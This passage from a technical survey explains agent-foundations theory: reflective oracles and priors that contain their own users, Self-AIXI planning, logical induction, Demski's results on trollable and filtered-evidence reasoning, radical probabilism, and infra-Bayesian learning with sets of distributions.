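Nachbar's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it requires every randomised strategy on the list to have a deterministic counterpart, and Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy that has none. They number all programs. In round $t$, their strategy queries the oracle for what the $t$th program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy on the list is one of these programs, so in at least one round it takes an action that the constructed strategy never takes in that round.

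Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it relies on continuously varying payoffs to rule out exact ties. Here the payoffs are computable, and the oracle can influence the players' expectations enough to create such ties. This reply is mathematically sound, but it won't reassure someone who thinks real players' payoffs do vary continuously, because small unknown differences in payoffs would break the exact ties that the players' random behaviour depends on.

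### Learning one part of a process

The same mixture has an advantage even for a forecaster who isn't playing a game. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers rules that describe only part of a process, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it". The odd bits may follow no pattern that a program could produce.

Solomonoff's ordinary mixture can fail to learn this rule, just as it could fail to learn that an agent's percepts copied its actions. With a reflective oracle, programs can use the mixture's forecasts, so the mixture includes a hypothesis that matches its forecasts on the odd bits and always predicts a copy on the even bits. Any difference in log loss between the two therefore comes from the even bits. If the hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the mixture's total log loss on the even bits is at most 13.9, whatever the odd bits are.

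Kusum's main theorem covers rules that involve chance and rules that give only a range. Suppose a program computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is a 1, and the true process always respects them. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the mixture's forecast at step $t$ to the permitted range, or zero if the forecast lies inside it. Then

$$\mathbb E_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\ \le\ \tfrac12\,(K+C)\ln 2,$$

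where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C=20$, the bound is the same as for an agent with a weight of $2^{-20}$ on the entire true process, but here the rule can leave most of the process undescribed.

This also solves Kosoy's problem of the agent that knew 60% of the even bits were 1s but had no correct hypothesis about the odd bits. If each even bit has a 60% chance of being a 1 regardless of the earlier bits, the reflective mixture's forecasts of the even bits approach 0.6. It is still unknown whether Solomonoff's ordinary mixture, rescaled so that its forecasts add up to one, always learns partial rules like this one when they involve chance.

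Another of Kusum's results holds on every sequence, without any assumption about a true process. It covers the steps at which the mixture's forecast of a 1 lies between 0.6 and 0.7, with less weight on forecasts near the ends of that range. If the total weight of these steps grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s gets arbitrarily close to the weighted average forecast. The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that makes the same forecasts, except for a slight shift in that range. If the mixture's forecasts there stayed too low, the ratio of the upward-shifted hypothesis's probability for the observed sequence to the mixture's would grow without limit, contradicting dominance.

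This is compatible with Belot's example, in which it snows exactly on the days when the forecast is below one half. On such a sequence, the mixture's forecasts must cluster around one half. Splitting the days by whether the forecast is below one half still reveals the errors, but Kusum's test doesn't allow sharp cutoffs like this.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that treat their own actions as part of what they are trying to predict. Each hypothesis $\lambda$, which they call a universe, gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. After a history $h$, the agent first conditions on its own action $a$ and then on the percept $e$ that follows:

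$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)},$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture over universes.

The agent's own choices are evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that may be running the same program. Each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent thinks the opponent's move will match its own with probability $q$, whichever move it makes, it expects $0.75q$ from cooperating and $1-0.75q$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above two thirds. A Cartesian agent would always defect in a single round, because its choice doesn't affect the opponent's. A prior that favours short programs makes the agent more likely to expect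 such similarities, because a universe in which two agents share code takes fewer bits to describe.

Theorem 3.11 of the paper applies Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem directly to the true universe, which combines the agent's actual policy with its actual environment. If $\rho$ dominates the true universe, then with probability one under that universe, the agent's forecasts merge with the true probabilities. The agent comes to predict its own behaviour and its percepts, as well as the behaviour of other agents to the extent that it affects those percepts.

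Meulemans and colleagues remark that the true universe depends on the agent's prior and on how it plans, because both affect what it does. The agent with two levers pulls the left one forever if its prior probability that the right lever is good is 0.1, but tries the right one if that probability is 0.2. These two agents live in different true universes, even though the machine is the same. So a designer can't write down the true universe first and then choose a prior that includes it. To include the true universe, the prior has to give weight to a universe in which an agent with that same prior and way of planning acts as this one does.

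Reflective oracles allow a prior to include its own user. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents and their environment are programs with access to the oracle, the prior includes the resulting universe, so the premise of Theorem 3.11 holds. Over time, each agent comes close to a best reply according to its own beliefs. This outcome need not be close to a Nash equilibrium. Two agents might cooperate forever because each believes the other would match a defection, and since neither defects, neither finds out whether that is true.

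### A second kind of oracle

The same paper proposes an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about only one mixture, such as whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is a 1 is above $p$. That mixture averages over programs that can consult this same oracle, so the definition is circular in the same way, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists.

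| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a question concerns | Any program that uses the oracle | The mixture over all such programs |
| Missing probability of programs that never halt | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs, with no rule for how | It stays missing, as in Solomonoff's mixture |
| Priors of different agents | May differ | Must be the same |
| Calls to the oracle | Unlimited | Limited for each output bit |
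| Planning | Over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps that can grow |

The second design is closer to Solomonoff's and to a machine-learning system that consults a single trained predictor. But it requires the agents to have more in common, and it may not remove all the arbitrariness, because nobody knows whether a given prior determines a unique inductor.

### Agents that doubt their own later choices

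An agent that predicts its own actions doesn't have to use those predictions when it plans. The optimal planner of Meulemans and colleagues ignores them and assumes it will carry out whatever plan it chooses. In the radioactive room, it could learn from its record that it presses the wrong button half the time and still go in expecting to press the right one.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. At each step it picks the action that looks best assuming it will later behave as the second mixture predicts. Since it keeps choosing improvements, it can learn to expect further improvements. Catt and colleagues showed that it approaches AIXI's behaviour under certain conditions, one of which is that its own policy is among the policies it considers. They didn't construct a class of policies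 that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues both show that reflective oracles provide one.

This is not enough to make the agent act well. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some universal machine and some computable environment, Self-AIXI never approaches the behaviour that would be best by its own beliefs about the environment, even though it has a grain of truth. The same is true of any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction after that. Their proof adapts the dogmatic prior.

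The "sink or swim" example, in which a swimmer might stop halfway, shows how this can happen. The agent jumps in only if it is at least 60% sure of arriving. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent expects to continue at each stroke with probability 0.9, so it gives itself only a 35% chance of arriving. If it plans the first five strokes and relies on self-prediction for the rest, the chance is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so it stays put. If it plans six, the chance is about 66% and it jumps in. For any fixed number of planned strokes, the agent will stay put if the crossing is long enough.

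An agent can overcome this by planning further ahead as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour approaches the best according to its beliefs if the number of steps it plans grows without limit and its calculation errors shrink to zero. But the more steps it plans, the less it uses what it has learned about itself. In the radioactive room, this would bring back the robot's misplaced confidence. Wyeth's theorem about self-trust would have offered another solution, but he has marked it as broken.

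### What a shared oracle assumes

These results show that a prior can include its own user when that user has unlimited computing power and a reflective oracle, which nobody can build. The oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate it with answers that eventually settle on the oracle's own, but Putnam's recipe still works against any computable approximation, as it did with Solomonoff's mixture.

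The players must also use the same oracle. Suppose Anne and Bob walk toward each other in a corridor, and they pass safely if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. One reflective oracle has everyone step left, and another has everyone step right. If Anne consults the first and Bob the second, they collide, even though each oracle is consistent. Over many meetings Anne could learn Bob's habit, because "always step right" is a simple program. But if Bob's behaviour depends on his oracle in a more complicated way, it may not be among the hypotheses that Anne's oracle makes available.

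A shared oracle therefore provides some of the coordination that learning was supposed to produce. Nachbar's theorem suggested that players have to be partly in equilibrium before the first round, and sharing an oracle is one way to meet that condition. The oracle selects among the consistent solutions, and all the players accept its selection without having learned it from one another. The papers prove that mutually consistent priors over a very large class exist, which was in doubt for more than twenty years, but they don't explain how separate agents would come to hold such priors.

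Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to justify, and suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is most natural for one agent predicting itself, because the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about its own behaviour and its environment. The environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, but it doesn't need to consult the oracle.

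## Guarantees that do not require a true hypothesis

A reflective oracle lets an agent have a true hypothesis about a world that contains it, but only if the agent has unlimited computing power. An agent smaller than its world may know the right laws but not what follows from them. Logical induction, radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism try to establish what such an agent can still be sure of, and each gives up part of the Bayesian framework.

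### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

Someone who knows exactly which program a machine runs may still be unsure of its output, either because they don't know the input, which they can find out only by looking, or because they know the input but haven't done the calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that probability theory handles only the first kind of uncertainty. If $A$ logically implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good discussed it in 1950.

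No program can meet the requirement for a theory as rich as arithmetic. Suppose a program gave probability one to every sentence that the standard axioms prove and zero to every sentence that they refute. A second program, $S$, could then take any sentence and return yes if its probability is above one half and no otherwise. A third program, $q$, could run $S$ on the sentence "$q$ outputs 0", then output 1 if $S$ returns yes and 0 if it returns no. If $S$ returns yes, $q$ outputs 1. The axioms prove this, since each step of the run can be derived from them, so they refute the sentence and $S$ should have returned no. If $S$ returns no, $q$ outputs 0, so the sentence is a theorem and $S$ should have returned yes.

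### True theorems that mislead

A more modest agent could start with probabilities that obey only simple logical rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add to one, and condition on theorems as a theorem prover finds them. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that anyone who chooses the order of the theorems can push this agent's probabilities up and down at will.

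The simplest version of the proof is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. Take a sentence $\varphi$ that the agent is unsure of. The agent's probabilities given $\varphi$ are also computable, so they cannot separate theorems from refutable sentences either. Some theorem $t$ must therefore have a probability of at most about one half given $\varphi$. The adversary shows the agent a proof of "$\varphi$ implies $t$", which is a theorem because $t$ is. The agent gave this sentence only about an even chance if $\varphi$ is true, but it is certain to hold if $\varphi$ is false. Conditioning on it therefore cuts the odds of $\varphi$ roughly in half. Ten such theorems lower the probability of $\varphi$ from 50% to about 0.1%. The adversary can then raise it again with theorems of the form "not-$\varphi$ implies $t$". If the axioms neither prove nor refute $\varphi$, the adversary can keep doing this forever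 without saying anything false.

Demski compares this to a mathematician who learns that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. The mathematician may then become less confident in the axiom.

The agent swings because it lacks a grain of truth about arithmetic. Let $c_n$ be its prior probability that the first $n$ theorems on some list are all true. As $n$ grows, $c_n$ falls toward a limit. If that limit were positive, then after conditioning on enough theorems the agent would give every other theorem a probability above two thirds. A program could then use these probabilities to separate provable sentences from disprovable ones, which no program can do. So the limit is zero, and the agent's total log loss on the theorems, $-\ln c_n$, grows without bound.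 The agent is in the same position as the one that swung between two false hypotheses about a fair coin, except that here no computable prior would have helped.

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how Sam Eisenstat got around the result. Eisenstat's agent assumes that nature announces sentences one by one, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution $m$ and skipping any that contradict earlier ones by simple logic. When the agent sees a theorem, it conditions on nature having announced that sentence next. Since any unsettled sentence $\varphi$ could always come next, its probability stays between $m(\varphi)$ and $1-m(\text{not-}\varphi)$. The agent's beliefs also converge to values that don't depend on the order of the theorems.

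However, the protection is weak. Since the values of $m$ add up to one, fewer than a thousand sentences can have a value above 0.001. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Demski has also called the prior "dumb" because it doesn't look for hidden rules and assumes that any law will be revealed directly.

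### Evidence that someone has chosen

Eisenstat's agent uses the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence, which is evidence that someone has selected. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who always opens another door with a goat behind it, opens door 3. Conditioning on "there is a goat behind door 3" leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely to hide the prize, but conditioning on "the host opened door 3" gives door 2 the correct probability of two thirds.

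In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that no computer can always follow this advice. He considers a listener who hears one sentence after another from a speaker, and four conditions on the listener:

1. It gives some probability to the speaker following any program that lists sentences.
2. It believes the speaker is honest, so given that the speaker says something, it is certain that it's true.
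3. Its probabilities for a sentence and its negation never add up to more than one.
4. A program can calculate its probabilities.

These conditions conflict if the speaker reads out the theorems of arithmetic in the order some simple program generates them. The next sentence is easy to predict, and after enough correct predictions the listener is more than 50% sure that the speaker will continue this way. A speaker who does so will eventually say every theorem, so by the second condition every theorem must already have a probability above one half. By the third, every refutable sentence must have a probability below one half. A program could again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

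Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. He suspects the first condition must also require positive weight on the particular order in which the speaker lists the theorems. He concedes that the standard treatment remains compelling in practice.

Commenters on the essay disagree about the cause. One blames the honesty condition because it covers everything the speaker will ever say, and suggests replacing it with a claim about the next thousand steps. Another thinks the mistake is to expect the listener to know everything the speaker will eventually say, and that honesty has little to do with it. Demski replies that a Bayesian cannot believe a hypothesis now and wait until later to believe its consequences. The main problem seems to be that conditioning requires the listener's other beliefs to reflect all the forecasts at once, even though the listener can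 calculate each one when it needs it.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the requirement that beliefs change only by conditioning. They treat the agent's probability for each sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$ as the price $P_n(\varphi)$ of a share that is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

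A trader is a program that places orders each day, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. It is efficient if its running time on day $n$ is at most polynomial in $n$. On each day, its holdings have a value under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with propositional logic and the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the prices if, over all days, these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

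For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10 dollars, and every share it has bought is now worth a dollar. It gains another 50 cents each day forever, so a logical inductor cannot keep its price at 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce prices that meet this criterion for any computable theorem prover. On day $n$, it combines the first $n$ traders into one large trader, limiting each one's budget so that the total risk is finite. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. If there is only one sentence to price, the program can raise the price while the trader would buy and lower it while the trader would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the price, either there is a price at which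 it does neither, or it still buys at a dollar or sells at zero, where it can't profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences. The program finds prices close enough to these to keep the day's gain below $2^{-n}$, so the total gain over all days is less than one dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the large trader could too, so none can.

### What a logical inductor learns

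The proof of convergence uses the same trader as the proof of Lévy's theorem, who buys below 0.4 and sells above 0.6. In that proof, the agent's own prior only assigned probability one to the trader not profiting forever. Here the criterion rules out endless profit, so the price of every sentence converges. This guarantee doesn't depend on a probability measure, and it holds for any computable order in which the theorems arrive. In the limit, theorems have a price of one and refutable sentences a price of zero.

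A logical inductor can also learn patterns before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes vastly longer to run with each input. The $n$th sentence says that its output on input $n$ is one of these numbers. The proof may be centuries away on day $n$, but the sentence's price that day approaches one as $n$ grows. If these prices kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy on those days, wait for the proofs, and profit without limit.

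If no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence of sentences, their prices approach the fraction that are true. For example, the price of "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1 for digits so remote that no efficient method can predict them.

Calibration is a more limited guarantee. If the price is near 80% infinitely often, then about 80% of the sentences with that price are true in the long run, provided their frequency settles down. It may never settle if, for example, one remote digit of π determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. An agent that can't predict the digits should price each sentence near 50%. But after four blocks, at least 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value, so the prices look badly calibrated. In such cases, the agent is guaranteed only to look well calibrated infinitely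 often. The guarantee is stronger for sentences spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out the earlier answers before the agent has to price the next one.

The inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. If the $n$th sentence says that some price on day $n$ will be between 0.6 and 0.7, then for large $n$ the inductor prices that sentence close to one whenever the price it describes is inside the range and not too near either end.

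One self-referential example is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 0.8". If the price is below 0.8, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 0.8 as $n$ grows. The price is then so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

This is similar to the forecast of one half in the town where nearly everyone avoids crowds. Each sentence is true or false once the price is set, and anyone who calculates the price to enough decimal places can tell which. The inductor's error on each sentence never shrinks, but no efficient trader can profit from it. Putnam's recipe defeats a logical inductor in the same way, by producing a sequence that neither the inductor nor any efficient trader can predict. A reflective oracle handles self-reference by randomising,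 while a logical inductor relies on traders being unable to respond to arbitrarily small differences in price.

### What logical induction leaves out

The main gap in this guarantee is that no program can calculate how long convergence takes for every theorem. Suppose one could calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of one. Another program could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for each margin, whether the price is still too low after the calculated day. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price eventually stays below one by a fixed amount, so the check would eventually reveal this. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so the first program cannot exist. Solomonoff's bound, by contrast, limits the total expected error, though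 not when the errors occur.

A logical inductor does not choose which questions to think about or which actions to take. It also never becomes certain of a general statement that the axioms can't prove, even if they prove every instance of it. An opponent with more computing power than the traders can exploit the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the method a partial solution.

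### Changing beliefs without conditioning

Richard Jeffrey's alternative to conditioning is much older than logical induction. Suppose someone glimpses a cloth by candlelight and comes away 70% sure that it is green and 30% sure that it is blue. They may have no proposition that captures exactly what they saw, so they have nothing to condition on. Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities of the colours $B_i$ as given and keeps the old conditional probabilities:

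$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A\mid B_i)\,P_{\text{new}}(B_i).$$

Suppose an agent now thinks a cloth is 70% likely to be green and 30% likely to be blue. If a green cloth has a 40% chance of selling and a blue one 80%, the chance of a sale is $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.8=0.52$. Jeffrey's wider view, radical probabilism, allows beliefs to change in other ways, including through thought alone. But one can describe almost any change of belief as a response to some imaginary evidence, so the view needs further limits on how an agent may revise its beliefs.

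In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski argues that an agent's beliefs should converge and be calibrated even if none of its hypotheses is true. An agent that thinks a fair coin's probability of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3 meets neither requirement if it updates by conditioning on the flips.

This agent's beliefs would converge if it gave each toss less weight than the last, so that heads on toss $t$ multiplied the odds in favour of 2/3 by $2^{1/t}$ instead of by 2, and tails divided them by the same factor. If the coin is fair, the agent's beliefs almost surely settle. If the bias is 2/3, the agent still becomes certain of that in the end, but very slowly. After a million tosses the odds are typically about 28 to 1, which ordinary conditioning would reach after about 14 tosses. Even with this slower learning, the agent isn't calibrated, because its forecast for a fair coin might settle at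 0.57 although heads comes up half the time.

Demski's argument for convergence uses a trader who buys low and sells high. One objection is that the traditional betting arguments for probability count only bets that are guaranteed to win. A trader who buys at 0.4 doesn't know that the price will ever return to 0.6, and may be left with a worthless ticket. Logical induction counts this trader anyway, because its test is only whether someone can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Demski has accepted that his proof doesn't work without this standard, and points instead to Sandy Zabell's paper *It All Adds Up*.

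Zabell's argument starts from dynamic coherence, the requirement that how an agent changes its beliefs doesn't expose it to a sure loss. This makes the agent's present probability equal to the one it expects to have later, so its probabilities form a martingale and the reasoning behind Lévy's theorem applies. But this shows only that the agent must expect its beliefs to converge. The agent who conditions on tosses of a fair coin is dynamically coherent, yet its beliefs swing back and forth forever. So Demski's stronger requirement, that beliefs converge in the actual world, depends on adopting the standard of logical induction.

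### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In infra-Bayesianism, developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent makes no assumption about which distribution in the set will apply at each step, and it judges an action by its lowest expected reward under any of them.

Suppose a coin is flipped once a day, and a hypothesis specifies only that the chance of heads is always between 0.6 and 0.9. Each day the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline. A winning bet pays 1, a losing one pays 0, and declining pays 0.5.

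| Choice | Expected reward if the chance of heads is 0.6 | If it is 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Bet on tails | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Decline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent bets on heads and expects at least 0.6 a day. The hypothesis allows the chance of heads to change every day, even in response to the agent's earlier bets, so it differs from uncertainty about a fixed bias. It remains true as long as the chance stays in the range.

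A hypothesis of this kind can be true even when every ordinary hypothesis must be false. In the town where people avoid crowds, every forecast was wrong, but "the chance of a crowd is between 0.1 and 0.9" is true whatever the forecaster announces. In matching pennies, "Bob may do anything" is true however Bob plays. If Anne relies only on that hypothesis, her best worst-case strategy is to flip a coin in every round, which breaks even on average. To do better against a predictable Bob, she needs a more specific hypothesis that is also true.

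Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an agent in the physical world needs hypotheses like these, because any exact description of the world would be far too large for it. A household robot might assign fixed probabilities to the movement of objects but only a set of probabilities to the behaviour of people. For a hypothesis $h$, let $h(a)$ be the set of distributions it allows after action $a$. Its value is the best reward the agent can guarantee,

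$$V_h=\max_a\ \min_{P\in h(a)}\ \mathbb E_P[r],$$

and regret over $T$ steps is $T\,V_h$ minus the agent's total expected reward. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average reward ends up at least close to $V_h$. When several hypotheses are true, the guarantee follows the most favourable one. If the chance of heads really stays between 0.8 and 0.9 and the agent also has that hypothesis, its average reward approaches at least 0.8.

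Appel and Kosoy prove bounds of this kind for broad classes of problems. In two special cases, regret over $T$ steps grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so a hundred times as many steps reduce the average regret per step about tenfold. Their estimation method works like a prediction market, much as logical induction does, but isn't computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for one such case, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. In a simplified version of the method, the learner records which combinations of action and average outcome seem possible. It picks the action with the best worst case according to this record, repeats it many times, and enlarges the record if the average outcome falls outside it. If the adversary never uses part of its permitted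 range, the learner never discovers that part and doesn't need to. The full method achieves regret of roughly $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time, but Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which suggests that no efficient method exists for them.

### Updating a set of distributions

Conditioning each distribution in a set separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a light will be red or blue with equal chances. If it is red, the agent can either pass and receive 0.4 or take a bet that pays 1 for a win. Under distribution $A$, the bet wins 20% of the time, and the agent receives 1 when the light is blue. Under $B$, the bet wins 90% of the time, and the agent receives nothing when the light is blue.

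Before seeing the light, the agent expects 0.6 under $A$ and 0.45 under $B$ if it plans to bet, and 0.7 and 0.2 if it plans to pass. The worst case is 0.45 for betting and 0.2 for passing, so it should plan to bet. But if the light is red and the agent conditions each distribution separately, the worst case for betting is 0.2 and passing yields 0.4, so it passes instead.

Infra-Bayesian beliefs avoid this by attaching a number to each distribution, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls an offset term. After a red light, the offset for $A$ records the 0.5 that the agent expected from a blue light, and the offset for $B$ is zero. With the offsets included, the worst cases are again 0.45 and 0.2, and the agent keeps to its plan.

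### The physicalist version

The agents in these regret theorems are still Cartesian, meaning that they are separate from the world they model. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explains in her interview with Filan, removes this separation. A hypothesis describes the physical world together with the outputs of programs, and a mathematical construction determines which programs that world runs. The agent's observation that a light is red becomes the claim that the world runs the agent's program with "red" as its input. A robot with two cameras needs no separate bridge hypothesis to link its circuits to what it sees. If the relevant circuit is crushed, the world no longer runs the robot's program.

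The agent's hypotheses also cover the outputs of programs, so it can be unsure about mathematics as well as physics. But its goals must be about which programs run and what they output, and the theory doesn't let it prefer that fewer programs run. It therefore couldn't aim to prevent a computation just because it considered the computation bad. The regret bounds for Cartesian learners don't cover this kind of agent.

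### How the guarantees compare

| | What it assumes | What it promises | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | A theorem prover that never contradicts itself | Prices converge, and no efficient trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk | No computable limit on how long learning takes, and no advice on how to act |
| Radical probabilism | Dynamic coherence (Zabell), or the trading standard of logical induction (Demski) | The agent expects to converge (Zabell), or its beliefs do converge and are calibrated (Demski) | No general rule for revising beliefs |
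| Infra-Bayesianism | At least one of the agent's sets always contains the true probabilities | Average reward close to the worst-case value of that set, or better, in the problems the theorems cover | A weak promise if the set is large, and slow calculation outside special cases |

Infra-Bayesianism still needs a true hypothesis, but a much less detailed one. An agent can always make its hypothesis true by including every distribution in it, but then it learns nothing useful. Infra-Bayesianism's guarantees also cover reward, which matters more to an agent that acts than the accuracy of its prices. Logical induction needs no true hypothesis about the patterns it learns, and it is the only one of the three with a worked-out account of how an agent learns mathematical facts it hasn't had time to calculate.

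Partial hypotheses don't remove the problem of unknown consequences, as a commenter on Demski's essay about filtered evidence shows. Suppose Bob and Carol take turns asking Anne questions and then revealing the answers. One partial hypothesis is that a repeated question always has the same answer, and Anne can use it by remembering what she has heard. Another predicts Carol's answers as they come, and Anne can use it by simulating Carol. Together, the two hypotheses imply the answer to any question Bob asks that Carol will later ask too, but Anne might have to simulate Carol far into the future to find it. She can therefore learn to act on both hypotheses and still get Bob's question wrong.
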